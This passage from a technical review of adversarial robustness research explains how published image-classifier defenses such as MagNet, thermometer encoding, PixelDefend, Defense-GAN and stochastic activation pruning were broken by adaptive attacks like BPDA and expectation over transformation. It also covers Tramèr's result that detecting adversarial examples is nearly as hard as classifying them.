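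MagNet's detector flags high-confidence adversarial examples, which lie far from natural images, and its reformer repairs low-confidence ones, which lie closer. When the attacker targeted the undefended classifier, MagNet detected or correctly classified at least 92% of adversarial examples on MNIST and more than 75% on CIFAR-10 in each of ten attack settings.

Meng and Chen admitted that a white-box attacker could defeat the reformer every time. They therefore claimed security only in a grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense except its weights. Borrowing the idea of a secret key from cryptography, they trained eight different autoencoders and picked one at random for each test. Adversarial examples made against one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% on the others. With a random choice, accuracy was about 81%, because one time in eight the defender picked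 the autoencoder that the attacker had used, and accuracy was then close to zero.

The attacker in this experiment targeted one autoencoder at the lowest confidence setting and hoped that the examples would transfer. A real attacker can train more than one. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and minimized

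$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

The first sum is for causing a misclassification after each reformer $R_j$, and the second is for keeping the reconstruction error $D_j$ below each detector's threshold $\tau_j$. The attackers set their own thresholds to reject 1% of natural images, ten times the share they assumed for the defender, to give the examples some margin. The attack used none of the defender's 16 autoencoders and still produced the chosen wrong label for 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret gave little protection because an example that fools 32 versions of a defense will usually fool a 33rd.

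Carlini and Wagner also broke two related defenses with their standard attack. One of them, APE-GAN, cleans the image with a generator network. To break it, they only had to include that network in the gradient calculation. Cleaning then moved the adversarial examples further from the original images, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

### From detection back to classification

These results concern particular detectors, and a better one could still be found. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason to doubt claims of easy detection. He proved that any robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large.

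Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It counts as robust on a natural image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The requirement on $x$ itself rules out a detector that rejects everything. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

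1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ to $\hat x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search covers only images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, which by the triangle inequality are within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The detector is robust there, so any image it accepts has the right label. The search always finds an accepted image, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector is robust. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

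A second theorem shows the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. It may also reject natural images on which the classifier was not robust.

The practical use of the result is as a plausibility check. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he took the worst case by adding up the false positives, the missed attacks and the ordinary classification errors. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, which none of the papers had mentioned. These are some of his comparisons:

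| Detector | Dataset and distance | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, 2017 | MNIST, $L_\infty$ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman, 2017 | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017 | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Xu, 2018 (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
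| Miller, 2019 | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Roth, 2019 | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of these papers had measured detection only against fixed attacks, which Tramèr considers the main reason for the inflated claims. Some later papers, including several from 2019, did test their detectors against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. The check can flag an inflated claim, but passing it is no evidence that a claim is true. Roth's claim passes because it falls below the classifier's 79%.

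The theorem does not prove that detection is impossible, and it leaves detection somewhat easier than classification, by a factor of two in the budget. It also ignores computation time. The classifier in the proof has to search all the images around an input, which is infeasible for a real network. Someone could therefore accept a detector's surprising results and reply that unlimited computation might well make robust classification possible.

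Tramèr considers this unlikely, because robust classification seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images and falls short only on new ones. His construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further training data, so it would have to make up for the missing data through search alone. He bases this argument on current evidence and does not prove it.

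Defenses with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. The best certified classifier he cites had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%. These accuracies are proven, so weak attacks cannot have inflated them.

The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual $L_p$ distances do, but the size of an adversarial patch, a small area that the attacker can change arbitrarily, does not. It is still unknown whether detecting patches is as hard as classifying correctly despite them, and whether the reduction can be made fast enough to use.

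## Image preprocessing that standard attacks could not differentiate

MagNet and APE-GAN clean images with neural networks, so an attacker can compute a gradient through both the cleaning step and the classifier. Other researchers chose cleaning steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values or rebuilding the picture from stored patches. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack make little progress against these defenses because they use the gradient to choose each change to the image.

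### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients. The term excludes gradient masking that a network learns during training, for instance by making its gradients point the wrong way.

Shattered gradients are gradients that are missing or wrong. They can come from an operation without a derivative or from numerical instability, such as the rounding in defensive distillation. A defender can also shatter gradients by accident, by using differentiable operations whose gradients do not lead to a higher loss.

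Stochastic gradients arise when a defense randomly changes the image or the network on every run at test time. A gradient computed on one run may then be inaccurate for the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, usually a loop that feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next. The gradient of such a loop is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, the product is about 0.00003 if each factor is 0.9 and almost 14,000 if each is 1.1, and neither gradient gives an attack a usable step.

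| Kind | ICLR 2018 defenses that relied on it | How Athalye and colleagues attacked them |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding, five image transformations, local intrinsic dimensionality | Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA); for local intrinsic dimensionality, high-confidence oblivious attacks |
| Stochastic | Switching off network units at random, resizing and padding the image at random | Averaging the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT) |
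| Vanishing or exploding | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | BPDA; reparameterization for an idealized Defense-GAN |

### A stand-in for the backward pass

Software computes a network's gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the loss and multiplies the layers' derivatives in reverse order. A rounding step works normally in the forward pass, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass multiplies the gradient by zero at that step.

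Let $g$ be the preprocessing step and $f$ the classifier, so that the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) = J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} ,$$

where the matrix $J_g(x)$ holds the derivative of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. The second factor is an ordinary classifier gradient, which the attacker can compute. Only $J_g$ causes trouble.

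Preprocessing has to keep the picture recognizable, or the classifier would fail on natural images too. Most of these steps therefore return something close to their input, $g(x) \approx x$. If $g$ returned exactly its input, $J_g$ would be the identity matrix. Athalye and colleagues put the identity matrix in its place:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \approx \nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

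The attacker cleans the current image with the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned image. This special case matches the straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2013 for training networks with stochastic units.

A defense might round each pixel to one of eight levels, spaced 1/7 apart. A pixel at 0.490 rounds down to 0.429, and moving it slightly changes nothing, so the true gradient is zero. An attack can instead use the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. If that gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack adds 0.004 per step, and after three steps the pixel is at 0.502 and rounds up to 0.571. The attacker has changed the input by 0.012, but the classifier receives a change of 0.143. Rounding magnifies small changes to a pixel near a rounding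 boundary, although it erases them when the pixel is far from one.

The general method covers any layer of a network. Let $a_0 = x$, and let $a_k$ be the values after layer $k$ of a network with $j$ layers. If layer $i$ has no useful derivative, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $s$ that gives roughly the same output and computes

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_1(a_0)^\top \cdots J_s(a_{i-1})^\top \cdots J_j(a_{j-1})^\top\, \nabla L(a_j).$$

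Every $a_k$ comes from the real network, including its real layer $i$. The stand-in $s$ contributes only its derivative.

The attacker uses the stand-in only in the backward pass, because using it in both passes would attack a different model. For example, if an attacker replaces $g$ with the identity function in both passes, only the undefended classifier remains, and the attack becomes an oblivious one, which these defenses had already withstood. Keeping the real step in the forward pass lets the attacker measure the defended model's loss and check whether the attack has succeeded. Athalye and colleagues report that substituting in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

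BPDA usually needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because its gradients are approximate. It can also help with differentiable layers whose derivatives are useless. But it isn't guaranteed to work, and a failed BPDA attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor approximation of the layer.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow took up Goodfellow's earlier explanation that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They tried to break the linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With $l$ levels, the $k$-th digit is

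$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6 and becomes 1111110000. A pixel of 0.69 has the same encoding, so the network's output does not change between the two values and the gradient is zero. A pixel of 0.71 becomes 1111111000, so the output jumps at 0.70 and has no derivative there.

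The encoding makes the direction of an attack hard to find, but it does much less to block the attack. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.031 can still push a pixel at 0.68 past the threshold at 0.70. If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, more than half would lie within 0.031 of a threshold.

Because ordinary gradient descent does not work on discrete digits, Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, which searches over the possible encodings. Against a CIFAR-10 model without adversarial training, it left 50% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with the stand-in

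$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

For a pixel of 0.66, the stand-in gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the real digits. The published formula rounds down, presumably by mistake, which would turn all ten entries into zeros. The first six entries each grow at the same rate as the pixel, so the attacker adds up the network's gradients with respect to those six digits. This sum leaves out the seventh digit, which would flip next if the pixel got brighter, so it gives a rather crude direction for changing the pixel.

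The attack reduced accuracy to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, so the encoding brought no measurable improvement over an ordinary model. A version that added adversarial training kept some robustness, but less than adversarial training alone.

### Quilts, crops and compressed images

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple:

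- Cropping takes 30 random 90-by-90 pieces of a 224-by-224 image, enlarges them to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value in three bits, which leaves eight levels.
- JPEG compression saves the image at quality 75 out of 100 and opens it again.

The other two rebuild the image. Total variance minimization keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest image $z$ that agrees with them. If $M$ is 1 for the pixels it keeps and 0 elsewhere, it solves

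$$\min_z\; \|M \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Small adversarial patterns increase these differences, so the solution tends to leave them out. Image quilting replaces the picture with a patchwork. For each part of the image, it looks through a database of one million clean 5-by-5 patches, finds the closest matches and picks one of them, at random in some of the experiments.

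Guo and colleagues considered total variance minimization and quilting the strongest of the five because they are random and hard to differentiate. They dismissed median filtering, which feature squeezing uses, as probably weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They also considered it a disadvantage that adversarial training produces a differentiable network. By this standard, a defense is stronger when an attacker has more difficulty computing a gradient, whether or not fewer adversarial examples exist.

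According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), total variance minimization slows classification because it solves an optimization problem for every image, and quilting lowers accuracy on natural images.

Guo and colleagues first attacked a standard network that labelled 76% of natural images correctly, then applied the transformations to the resulting adversarial images. Cropping restored accuracy to between 40% and 60%, and total variance minimization and quilting restored it to between 30% and 40%. All five transformations worked much better with networks trained on transformed images. Quilting then withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks computed on the original network. When Guo and colleagues computed the attacks on the retrained networks instead, the better transformations still left up to 50% accuracy.

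The attacker did not take the transformation into account in any of these tests. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's weights but does not know about the defense, though at one point they describe such a result as white-box robustness. They argued that knowing the transformation would not help an attacker much, but they left attacks designed around it to future work.

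Athalye and colleagues applied EOT to cropping, which is random but differentiable. They used BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, with the identity function as the stand-in. Total variance minimization and quilting needed both methods together. The strongest defenses had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, where the perturbation's Euclidean length is 1% of the image's. The new attacks reduced this accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

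Quilting can be attacked even though the classifier receives only clean patches, because the attacker influences which patches the algorithm selects. A small change to one part of the image can make a different patch the closest match, and the resulting image can be misclassified. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the defense, told Athalye and colleagues that it may be stronger against an attacker who lacks full information about the exact quilting process. That is a weaker claim than white-box security, and such an attacker could try to imitate the process with their own patches, much as Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders to attack MagNet.

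### PixelDefend

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used PixelCNN, a generative model that learns what natural images look like. PixelCNN goes through an image row by row and gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values of a pixel, given all the pixels before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the pixels' actual values gives the probability of the image. Adversarial images had much lower probabilities than natural ones, which suggested that classifiers fail on them because training images rarely resemble them.

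PixelDefend changes each image to make it more probable. It goes through the colour values in turn, replacing each with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original on the 256-step scale. The unmodified classifier then labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, the strongest of several attacks reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8/255. With PixelDefend, the same network had an accuracy of 71% at 2/255, 46% at 8/255 and 24% at 16/255. These attacks targeted only the classifier, not PixelDefend's preprocessing.

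Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purification and the classifier together, by writing out the whole purification as one differentiable network and running an iterative attack on it. The network needed a prediction step for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which made it so deep that its gradients vanished. After about ten hours of computing, the attack had returned 100 images identical to the originals. Song and colleagues also expected such attacks to be hard because gradient methods could not reliably increase an image's probability under PixelCNN, and because they had trained the classifier and the generative model separately, so a change that fools one should not automatically fool the other. They published their code and invited others to attack it.

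BPDA never computes a gradient through PixelCNN, so the first two difficulties do not arise. PixelDefend changes each value by at most 16 steps out of 255, so the purified image stays close to its input and the identity function is a natural approximation of the purification. Athalye and colleagues ran the purification on every forward pass and skipped it on the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They did not attack exactly the same system, because they used a newer version of PixelCNN for which trained weights were available, but their classifier had reached 95% accuracy on natural images.

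The attack also takes much less computing time than the one Song and colleagues tried, which failed and took six minutes per image. Their implementation of purification processed 3.6 images per second, so purification would take about 28 seconds per image over 100 attack steps. Computing time would be a weak protection anyway, and Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust when an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

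### Defense-GAN and reparameterization

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, also replaced the input with a more natural image, but allowed much larger changes. They used the generator $G$ of a generative adversarial network, which turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into an image. After training on clean digits, $G$ should produce only images that resemble digits. To classify an image $x$, Defense-GAN searches for

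$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. This is a projection onto the set of images that $G$ can produce. A natural digit should have a close copy in this set, while an adversarial pattern should disappear. No formula gives $z^*$, so the defense runs a fixed number of gradient descent steps from several random starting points.

Samangouei and colleagues expected this loop to make white-box attacks difficult. They attacked it by unrolling it into one long computation and differentiating through every step. According to Athalye and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner attack then fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%, even with no limit on distortion. An attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into an 8, so such low success rates suggest that the gradient was broken.

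Athalye and colleagues first avoided the loop through reparameterization. Suppose a defense transforms its input by some procedure $g$ that is hard to differentiate. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs $g$ leaves unchanged, so that

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad\text{for every } z .$$

The attacker then writes the adversarial image as $x' = h(z)$ and searches over $z$ instead of over pixels. The defended model computes $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can calculate the gradient without differentiating $g$.

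For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of $h$ is the generator itself. A perfect projection would leave any image of the form $G(z)$ alone, because its distance to the set is already zero. The attack therefore minimizes

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where the first term keeps the image close to the original digit $x$ and the second pushes it towards a misclassification. The gradient passes through $G$ only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. With 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, the attack found an adversarial example every time. These examples needed an average distortion of 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist even among the images that the generator considers natural, and this undermines the idea behind the defense. Ilyas and colleagues developed a nearly identical defense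 at about the same time and found the same weakness.

However, the examples did not fool the actual Defense-GAN. Its gradient descent starts from random points and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it often ends at an image slightly different from its input. This difference was usually enough to undo the attack. With a perfect search, Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy, so the actual defense's remaining robustness came from errors in its search.

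Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real search with BPDA, as they had PixelDefend. This reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with distortions of up to 0.0051. By their count, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and Defense-GAN partly. The identity function approximates Defense-GAN's projection less well than PixelDefend's, because nothing limits how far the projection moves the image and the random starts add noise. The 55% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it applies to MNIST, the easiest of the usual datasets. Samangouei and colleagues made no claim for CIFAR-10.

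### What "white-box" meant at CVPR

Two defenses at CVPR in 2018 also cleaned images before classification. The first, from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbours and then smooths the result with wavelet denoising. As *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) explains, pixels that probably belong to the main object are less likely to be replaced, so most replacements are in the background.

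The second defense is a neural network that removes noise. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, noticed that ordinary denoisers leave a little adversarial noise behind, which grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. They therefore trained their denoiser to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned image match its response to the original, unattacked image, instead of merely matching the pixels. The method won a competition on defenses at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by a large margin.

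Athalye and Carlini attacked both defenses on ImageNet in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), with a budget of 4/255, smaller than the original papers had used. They used BPDA to approximate gradients through the pixel replacement, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Their targeted attacks succeeded on 97% of images, counting only those for which the defended model gave the chosen label in at least nine of ten random runs.

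Breaking the denoiser required no new technique, because it has ordinary gradients and no randomness. Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label every time.

Liao and colleagues had claimed robustness to white-box attacks, but their attacker knew only the classifier, not the denoiser. They acknowledged that, in Carlini and Wagner's terms, these "should be called oblivious attacks". The two groups therefore disagreed about whether robustness to an attacker unaware of the defense is worth claiming, not about any measurement.

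Athalye and Carlini replied that Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses fail even against it. Many earlier defenses had already withstood such an attacker. A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Even in a black-box setting, the attacker may know the defense method and lack only its exact parameters.

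Their argument is convincing for a published defense. Liao and colleagues released their method, code and trained weights, so they could hardly assume that attackers wouldn't know about the defense. Liao's results do show that the denoiser removes the noise left by existing attacks, which may be of some use if no attacker adapts to it. But readers who saw "white-box" in the abstract would have expected the defense to withstand attackers who know about the denoiser.

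### A sparse Fourier transform with ordinary gradients

Defenders can also wrongly believe that a system has no gradients. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, addressed $L_0$ attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. Their defense relied, as JPEG compression does, on the fact that most natural images need only a few large coefficients when written as a sum of wave patterns. A single corrupted pixel instead affects the coefficients of all the patterns.

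The defense uses this contrast to separate a corrupted image $y$ into a clean image and an error $e$. Let $F$ be the transform into wave patterns. Starting from zero for both, the defense repeats two updates:

$$\hat x \leftarrow \text{the } k \text{ largest coefficients of } F(y - e), \qquad e \leftarrow \text{the } t \text{ largest entries of } y - F^{-1}\hat x .$$

The first update estimates the image after subtracting the suspected error, and the second attributes the largest remaining differences to the attacker. For MNIST, $k$ was 40 of 784 coefficients. The classifier trains on images compressed the same way so it can recognize the recovered ones.

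Bafna and colleagues proved that the recovered coefficients are close to the true ones for any choice of up to $t$ corrupted pixels, as long as the image has few large coefficients and $t$ is small enough. In their tests on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy from 87.8% to 0%, and the correction brought it back to 85.7%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 0% and recovered to 72.8%. When the older pixel-picking attack changed 55 pixels, the defense still classified 77.7% of MNIST digits correctly.

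These attacks targeted the classifier without the correction step. Bafna and colleagues considered whether someone might design an image that becomes an adversarial example after correction, but thought it was unclear how anyone would do this, "as our defense is non-differentiable". They argued that random starting values would make such an attack fail with high probability, but did not use them in their experiments because no existing attack targeted the defense.

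Tramèr and colleagues found every part of the procedure differentiable. The transform is linear, and keeping the largest entries while setting the others to zero has a well-defined gradient except at exact ties. They only had to rewrite the correction step in software that computes derivatives automatically and place it in front of the classifier. The unmodified $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack then fooled the combined system by altering a median of 14.8 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had needed 15 for an undefended network, so the correction step made no measurable difference.

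Tramèr and colleagues doubted the reported numbers before they ran the attack, because other researchers had shown that changing 25 pixels of an MNIST digit can be enough to change how people read it. A classifier that is still right three times out of four after 55 pixel changes would have to recognize digits that people no longer can.

The attack is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the distance between the recovered image and the compressed original but not the classifier's error on the recovered image. A small remaining difference can be enough to fool an ordinary network. Bafna and colleagues had conceded that some adversarial examples might lie within that distance, though they expected few. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not establish how many altered pixels the defense can tolerate in an image as small as an MNIST digit.

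## Randomized defenses and attacks that sampled the randomness once

Bafna and colleagues only considered adding randomness, but other researchers built defenses around it. At test time, these defenses randomly shift the image, switch off parts of the network or blend in other pictures. The same input can therefore get a different answer on each run, and even a white-box attacker cannot know the random choices in advance.

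### Why one gradient misleads

Let $f_r$ be the model with one particular draw $r$ of its randomness. An attacker who computes a single gradient learns how to fool $f_r$, but the defender then classifies the image with a new draw. Part of that gradient is common to all draws and will still help the attacker on the next run, while the rest is specific to $r$ and acts as noise.

The attacker should therefore raise the average loss over all draws. If draw $r$ has probability $p_r$, the gradient of this average is

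$$\nabla_x \sum_r p_r\, L\big(f_r(x), y\big) = \sum_r p_r\, \nabla_x L\big(f_r(x), y\big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big).$$

The equality holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. To approximate the sum, the attacker runs the model $n$ times and averages the $n$ gradients. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and Carlini and Wagner had already used the idea against the dropout detector. The equality holds only if the probabilities $p_r$ do not depend on the image. If they do, the derivative has a second term, which the averaged gradients leave out.

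Averaging $n$ independent gradients divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so ten samples cut it by a factor of about 3.2. PGD under $L_\infty$ uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the average gradient for some pixel is 0.2 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One sample then has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of ten samples 74%, and the average of a hundred 98%. If every pixel were like this, a step based on one sample would move 58% of the pixels the right way and 42% the wrong way, achieving 16% of the gain from a perfect step. A step based on ten samples would achieve 47%.

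Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for physical objects, where camera angle and lighting vary randomly. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when photographed from a new angle. EOT samples new rotations, shifts, brightness changes and noise at every step of the attack. On 1,000 ImageNet images, its examples produced the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. The group also 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. EOT also works when the defender applies the random transformation.

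### Resizing and padding at random

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) enlarged each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 black frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The classifier needs no retraining. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense came second of 107 entries in the NIPS competition that Liao and colleagues won.

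Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern. They called this "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge. Their own attacks used no pattern, one fixed pattern, or 21 fixed patterns (five sizes, with up to five positions each). The table shows the accuracy of one defended network on images that it classified correctly without the defense.

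| Patterns the attacker optimized for | Fast gradient sign method, budget 10/255 | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 52.4% | 96.9% |
| One | 51.8% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 32.8% | 62.9% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns it had optimized for, but only to 62.9% on random ones. Athalye and colleagues concluded that it had overfitted to the fixed set. When Xie and colleagues optimized examples for three of four possible positions in a smaller experiment, the network still classified 70.2% of them correctly in the fourth. They took such results as evidence that adversarial examples rarely transfer between patterns. But unless the attacker asks for high confidence, Carlini-Wagner examples are barely across the boundary between two classes, and a one-pixel shift can undo them. The one-step method, normally much weaker, did better here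 because it uses the full perturbation allowed. Optimizing for 21 patterns instead of one had also lowered accuracy against the Carlini-Wagner attack by 34 percentage points, so there was good reason to expect more patterns to lower it further.

EOT needs only a sample of the 12,528 patterns. It draws new ones at every step, so there is no fixed set to overfit to. With this attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0% and obtained the chosen wrong label for every image. They used a budget of 0.031, smaller than the 10/255 (0.039) used for the 32.8% result.

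A randomized model may misclassify an image on some runs and not on others, so they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong on all ten of ten runs. An example that fools the model on 90% of runs passes this test only 35% of the time, and one that fools it on 99% of runs passes 90% of the time. An accuracy of 0% under this rule means that the examples worked for almost every pattern. Counting a single error in ten runs as a success would overstate the attack's success, because a model that misclassifies a natural image on 5% of runs makes at least one error in ten runs 40% of the time without any attack.

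### Stochastic activation pruning

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) uses game theory to argue for randomness. When two players try to outguess each other, as a goalkeeper and a penalty taker do, the best strategy is usually to choose at random. This argument supports randomness in general but does not show that any particular random defense is good.

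Their defense switches off some of the values that each layer of a trained network computes, preferring to keep the large ones. For a layer with values $h_1, \dots, h_m$, it makes $s$ random draws, in which value $j$ comes up with probability proportional to its size. It keeps every value that comes up at least once, which happens with probability

$$q_j = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}\right)^{s},$$

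and divides it by $q_j$ to make up for the times it is missing. In a layer of 1,000 values with 1,000 draws, a value of average size survives 63% of the time, one three times as large 95% of the time, and one a tenth as large under 10% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues wrote that Dhillon and colleagues had tested the defense only with a single gradient step. Most of the tests did use a single step, with the gradient averaged over 100 runs, but Dhillon and colleagues also tried a short iterative attack on CIFAR-10 with ten runs per step. With a budget of 4 on the 256-level scale, and thus four steps, this attack left 76.7% accuracy. Adversarial examples made on the unpruned network left only 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defense therefore did better than one who attacked it directly, which suggests that the defense was masking its gradients. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference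 to the noise and to the computation needed to attack the pruned model, since a single gradient for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues ran a full iterative attack with ten gradients per step. They first fixed a numerical instability in which dividing by $q_j$, which is close to zero for small values, made the gradients explode. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015. At 0.031 it fell to 0%, or to below 10% under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

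These figures turned out to describe a weakened version of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that the original defense averages its output over many runs, and that Carlini had left out this step when he rebuilt it. To match the published accuracy of about 83% on natural images, he had doubled the number of draws per layer. An activation of average size was then kept 86% of the time instead of 63%, so the network was less random than it should have been.

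Averaging gradients mostly failed against the correct version, producing the chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images even with more than 10,000 steps. Examples made on the unpruned network succeeded on 70%, which again suggested masked gradients. Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, applying the pruning only in the forward pass. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

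The defense is still broken, but it is no longer an example of EOT succeeding. BPDA may have worked better for two reasons, though Dhillon and Carlini tested neither. First, dividing by $q_j$ makes each value correct on average, so the unpruned network is a reasonable approximation of the average pruned one and has no sampling noise. Second, the image also affects which values survive, so averaged gradients omit the second term mentioned earlier, however many samples the attacker takes. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often makes an attack worse. They also note that the mistake was discovered only because both groups had published their code.

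### Mixup inference

By 2019 most new defenses came with an adaptive attack, and their authors usually knew about EOT. Some of them still mishandled the randomness.

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, used networks trained on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. At test time, the defense mixes the input $x$ with a randomly chosen natural image $s$,

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\, s,$$

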